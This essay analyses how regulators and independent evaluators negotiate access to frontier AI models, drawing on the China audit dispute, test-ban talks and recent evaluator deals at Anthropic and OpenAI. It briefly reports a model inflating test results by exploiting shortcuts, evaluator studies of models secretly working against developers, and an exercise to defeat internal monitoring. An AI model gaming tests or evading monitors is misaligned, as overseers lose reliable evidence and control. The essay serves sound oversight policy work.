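An AI developer that can sell its model during access talks is in much the same position as China before 2020. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market resembles the threat of delisting, if the model is for sale in Europe and the developer is free to decide whether to grant access. When the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, the companies were more like the Chinese accounting firms, because a British fine would have penalized them without changing the White House's position.

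The audit dispute also shows that a signed agreement can bring little access. The 2013 memorandum looked like progress but produced few documents, whereas under the 2022 agreement the PCAOB spent nine weeks checking before it announced that it had full access. The PCAOB's three conditions have close parallels in AI. Testers can ask to choose which version of a model they test, to see its documentation without redactions, and to question the engineers who built it. Outsiders can't tell whether the published deals between agencies and developers are more like the 2013 agreement or the 2022 one unless they know whether those deals include such rights.

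The closest parallel with the test ban talks is the link between outside detection and inspection. The more testers can learn through a model's public interface, the less they need the helpful-only version, just as better seismographs reduced the need for site visits. The 1963 treaty was easier to reach because it required no inspections, and a deal limited to the public interface would be fairly easy to reach for the same reason. But such a deal could miss whatever the safeguards hide, much as the treaty left out underground tests.

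### What doesn't carry over

AI models change far faster than anything in these disputes. The inspectors in Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022 examined finished audits of accounts that mostly dated from 2021, and the delay hardly made the papers less informative. Anthropic, by contrast, released three versions of Mythos in about five months. If a law gave the company three years to comply, it would release several generations of models before the law had any effect. Even a delay of 20 months, the time between the delisting law and the Chinese agreement, would be far too long. The test ban negotiators could return to the same question after five years, but nobody would still be using an AI model that a regulator had waited that long to examine.

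AI developers are private companies, while the parties in both older disputes were governments. A company must obey the courts of the countries where it does business, so its promises are easier to enforce than the Soviet Union's were. It can also leave a market if the government there demands too much. And because its competitors would profit from a leak, a company has to care who sees its technology even when it trusts the government requesting access.

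The largest difference from these older inspections is that an AI tester may need the model itself. The audit inspectors wanted to read papers, and the test ban inspectors wanted to look at the ground above a suspicious tremor. Neither group asked to handle what the other side most feared losing, but an AI tester does when asking for the helpful-only version or a copy of the weights. Developers therefore have a better reason than China had to refuse the deepest kinds of access. The difference is much smaller when testers work on the developer's own servers, where they can query the model but can't take it away.

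The PCAOB also inspected firms against published auditing standards. An accounting firm knew roughly what would count as a deficiency, and it had a year to correct problems with its quality control before the board made them public. AI testers and developers still lack a shared standard, so a developer that opens its model to inspection risks being faulted on grounds it couldn't have predicted, which was less of a risk for KPMG.

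## What shortens the delay?

Developers and regulators could settle the terms of access before there is a model to evaluate, just as an accounting firm can read the inspection standards before the inspectors arrive. That should help when talks are slow because the developer knows something the regulator doesn't, but it helps much less when the developer fears a leak. Each remedy addresses only one or two causes of delay, so a regulator that misjudges why its talks are slow may choose one that doesn't speed them up.

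### Agreeing before there is anything to hide

In the first screening example, the regulator valued access at 6 but didn't know whether it cost the developer 1 or 4, and a high-cost developer lost a month. Both sides could have done better by signing before the developer built the model, when it would have known only that access would cost it 2.2 on average. With a concession of 3.3, the developer would have gained 1.1 on average, compared with 0.9 under screening, and the regulator would have kept 2.7 instead of 2.5.

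Agreeing on terms early helps even more in the version with hazardous models, where some developers waited over three months. Access there was worth 3.6 on average and cost 2.2, so a concession of 3 would have suited both sides if they had agreed on it before the developer ran its own tests.

The weakness of standard terms is that a developer may want to renegotiate once the model exists. If it promised access for 3.3 and access turns out to cost 4, it loses 0.7 by keeping its word. Terms that cover several models reduce the temptation, because the cheap cases make up for the expensive ones. Without such terms, a court or a law has to hold the developer to the deal.

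A law could also impose a standing duty on developers to give the regulator access to every model above a published threshold. A request would then no longer suggest suspicion, and the regulator would not have to interpret refusals, because developers could not lawfully refuse. The AI Act does not impose this duty. The Commission decides case by case when to demand access, so a developer that receives a demand can reasonably wonder what prompted it.

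Illinois comes closer, with a law that requires the AI developers it covers to undergo audits from 2028. Because the requirement applies to all of them, it doesn't single anyone out. It is less clear how much the law will help testers, since an auditor can check a company's procedures without testing its models, as the auditor in the White House Accord would. 2028 is also a long way off for an industry that replaces its models within months.

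The main objection to standing duties is that they become outdated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators used to treat models as chatbots that answer a question. Newer models use tools and work through many steps, and the software around them can change the results. A duty written for chatbots would have given testers the wrong kind of access. The law should probably specify who gets access, to which version and how soon, and let the testers choose the tests.

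### Letting the results set the terms

Optimistic parties need a deal that doesn't require them to resolve their disagreement. Suppose access starts with a week of agreed tests. If the testers find nothing serious, they continue with only the ordinary version of the model, which is worth 80 points to the developer and 20 to the regulator. If they find something serious, they get the helpful-only version and several more weeks, which is worth 20 points to the developer and 80 to the regulator.

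The developer puts the chance of a clean result at 0.9 and the regulator puts it at 0.4. If they don't sign, the model's record over the next month will settle the argument, and they will then agree on one of the same two packages. Both have a monthly discount factor of 0.8. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | Developer expects | Regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a month | 59 | 45 |
| Split the points evenly today | 50 | 50 |
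| Start today and let the tests decide | 74 | 56 |

The developer rejects an even split because it expects 59 points from waiting. No other fixed split would satisfy both sides either, since together they want 104 points and there are only 100. But both prefer a split that depends on the test results. Each expects the results to favor it, so neither has to persuade the other.

The hard part is defining a serious result. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. If a deal had widened access at ten hours, that review would have moved 60 points from the regulator to the developer.

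Results also depend on how much computing the testers use. In the British institute's cyber tests, performance rose by up to 59 percent when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A tester who wants wider access could use more tokens to raise the scores, and a developer that controls the budget could set a low one. So the agreement has to fix the budget and the scoring in advance, or leave both to an evaluator with no stake in the result.

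Neither side of any existing access deal has disclosed such a clause. The British institute's tiers of testing come closest, since a worrying result leads to longer tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that talk of verification is therefore premature. This objection is weaker for hacking skills, where testers can see whether an attack worked, so contingent terms would be easiest to try there.

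### Secure rooms and small steps

If testers work on the developer's premises, the developer doesn't have to trust them to protect a copy of the weights. The developer can also widen their access in small steps, such as opening one more database or adding another week, so that no single concession shifts much power.

METR's access at Anthropic widened in stages. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review of a pilot risk report in October 2025, then an attempt in March 2026 to defeat the company's internal monitoring. In August, METR began eleven weeks of research using Anthropic's internal data, and in October it got something close to an employee's access. The parties could see how each stage went before starting the next. But the process took about a year, and a regulator that began with the same first step today would learn little about today's models.

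Developers also want limits on how evaluators use what they learn. In October, AI companies and evaluators discussed having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at the same time, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These measures reduce the risk of leaks, but employees may say less when a colleague is watching, and long cooling-off periods would keep scarce experts out of work that needs them.

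### The evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator that both sides trust could see what the developer won't show a regulator and report only its conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

In the talks that followed, according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

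Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

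SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is on the lowest of three tiers. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also due to evaluate models, but that arrangement is at an early stage.

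UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and that it compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank inspector works for an authority that can punish the bank.

METR's eleven-week study offers some evidence of how independent such work can be, although it was separate from the new programme. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.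 According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought that keeping the details from other developers was worth it.

Anthropic let METR publish a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders learn METR's conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

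### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will study, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes many of the agreements' limits. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The table compares the agreements with the two arrangements at Anthropic whose terms are clearest.

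| Evaluator | What it studies | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Without approval, but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects staff contacts and can withhold information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
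| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower scope than METR had proposed | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Publishes findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

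The entries on redaction follow what OpenAI told Reuters is its standard practice. OpenAI also said that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It can examine some unreleased models, training data, behaviour that monitors flagged, and records of how OpenAI intervened. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field has no standards yet, and that it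 expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, which is hard to dispute given the published terms. OpenAI's weaker terms also took longer to agree than Anthropic's. Amodei and Altman made their promises on 12 September. METR got access at Anthropic 33 days later, while OpenAI's agreements took 65 days. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had worked with METR for years, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference.

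NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. ITPro's account of the OpenAI agreements doesn't cover who pays the other three. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate may face a conflict of interest. An evaluator that takes no money still depends on the developer for its next invitation, because both companies choose their evaluators.

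### Can private evaluators stand in for governments?

Private evaluators can make it easier for government testers to get access. METR says it works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so its methods can reach both. Its terms at Anthropic also show that a developer can give outsiders access to its internal systems without handing over the weights. A developer that has given six METR employees this access will find it harder to argue that giving it to six government testers would be too risky.

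Private evaluators can't replace government testers, who may have classified knowledge about attackers and can warn people with the power to act. A private evaluator can publish its concerns, but the developer can end the arrangement. Private testing may even delay government access, because a developer that already works with a respected evaluator gains less from a deal with an agency. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer signed with a private firm to avoid an agency that was about to grow stronger.

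The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to involve would be a compromise. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

### Common terms and a stated default

When both sides fear setting a precedent, one set of terms for all governments and developers would give them less reason to hold out. In the earlier example with precedents on both sides, common terms could at best cut the average wait from about 59 months to 13, which is still far too long to wait to evaluate an AI model.

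METR, a private evaluator, has already run a shared exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The one-month pilot in early 2026 examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR could not fine the companies, so governments might find such an exercise harder to run. Governments also want different things, as Washington showed when it asked to test models before London. If every government has to agree to the common terms, the least ambitious one may decide how deep the tests go.

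Time limits can discourage holding out, but only if both sides know what happens if the talks fail. If the developer may launch anyway, a time limit puts most of the pressure on the agency. A ban on launching would pressure the developer, as the delisting threat pressured China, but an agency that likes the ban might then stall. A default access package that takes effect if talks fail avoids both extremes. For example, the agency could get two weeks to run its standard tests on the developer's premises.

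Suppose the default package is worth 30 to the agency, and a full deal is worth 100 to the two sides together. In the earlier example, where the launch date might slip, the agency would have had to accept 5 on the last day, and its doubts about the date made both sides wait. A deadline fixed by law removes those doubts. On the last day, the developer has to offer the agency 30 and can keep 70. With a discount factor of 0.95, these amounts are worth 28.5 and 66.5 a month earlier. They add up to 95, which is less than the 100 a full deal is worth, so the two sides can settle immediately.

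The main objection is that if the default is better for each side than giving in, both will wait for it instead of bargaining. In the example where each side demands 0.7, a side that gives in gets 0.3, so neither gives in if the default is worth 0.35 to each. The time limit then caps the delay, but the testers get only the standard package. The American order of June 2026 gives testers up to 30 days but has no default, so it doesn't cap the delay.

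### What haste costs

Testers who start late or finish early may miss important problems. METR had seven days with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. For GPT-5 it had three weeks and delivered preliminary results on 1 August 2025, six days before the release, which left OpenAI little time to fix anything serious. After the attack on Hugging Face, the outside investigators first got two days at OpenAI and eventually six, Mother Jones reports. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

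A hurried agency may also test the wrong version, such as an early checkpoint that differs from the released model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure hardware could confirm that the tested code and weights match the deployed ones. Until the hardware can do this reliably, the agency can ask to repeat its most important tests on the final version.

Officials who need an agreement to announce may accept weak terms, which then become the starting point for the next talks. The OpenAI agreements show how this could happen even with capable evaluators. Each of the four evaluators can do useful work under its own terms, but future evaluators may struggle to get the broader access that Altman promised.

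Fast access also gives the parties less time to check security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. OpenAI has described incidents in outside cyber tests of its models. At the British institute, testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, to make the tests realistic. At the testing firm Irregular, a set-up mistake that more preparation could have prevented gave supposedly isolated models access to the internet.

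A last invented example compares testing now with waiting for deeper tests. A model stays on the market for six months. Shallow tests would find 40 percent of its flaws and deep tests 80 percent. Each repair helps only for the months that remain, so the benefit is the share of flaws found multiplied by those months. Shallow tests today give 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Deep tests after two months of talks give 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, but if the talks last longer than three months, the shallow tests would have been better.

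Doing shallow tests now and deep ones after two months is better than both, at 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.0. But once a developer can say that government experts have tested its model, it has less reason to agree to a second round. An agency that accepts the quick deal should therefore write the date and terms of the deeper tests into it.
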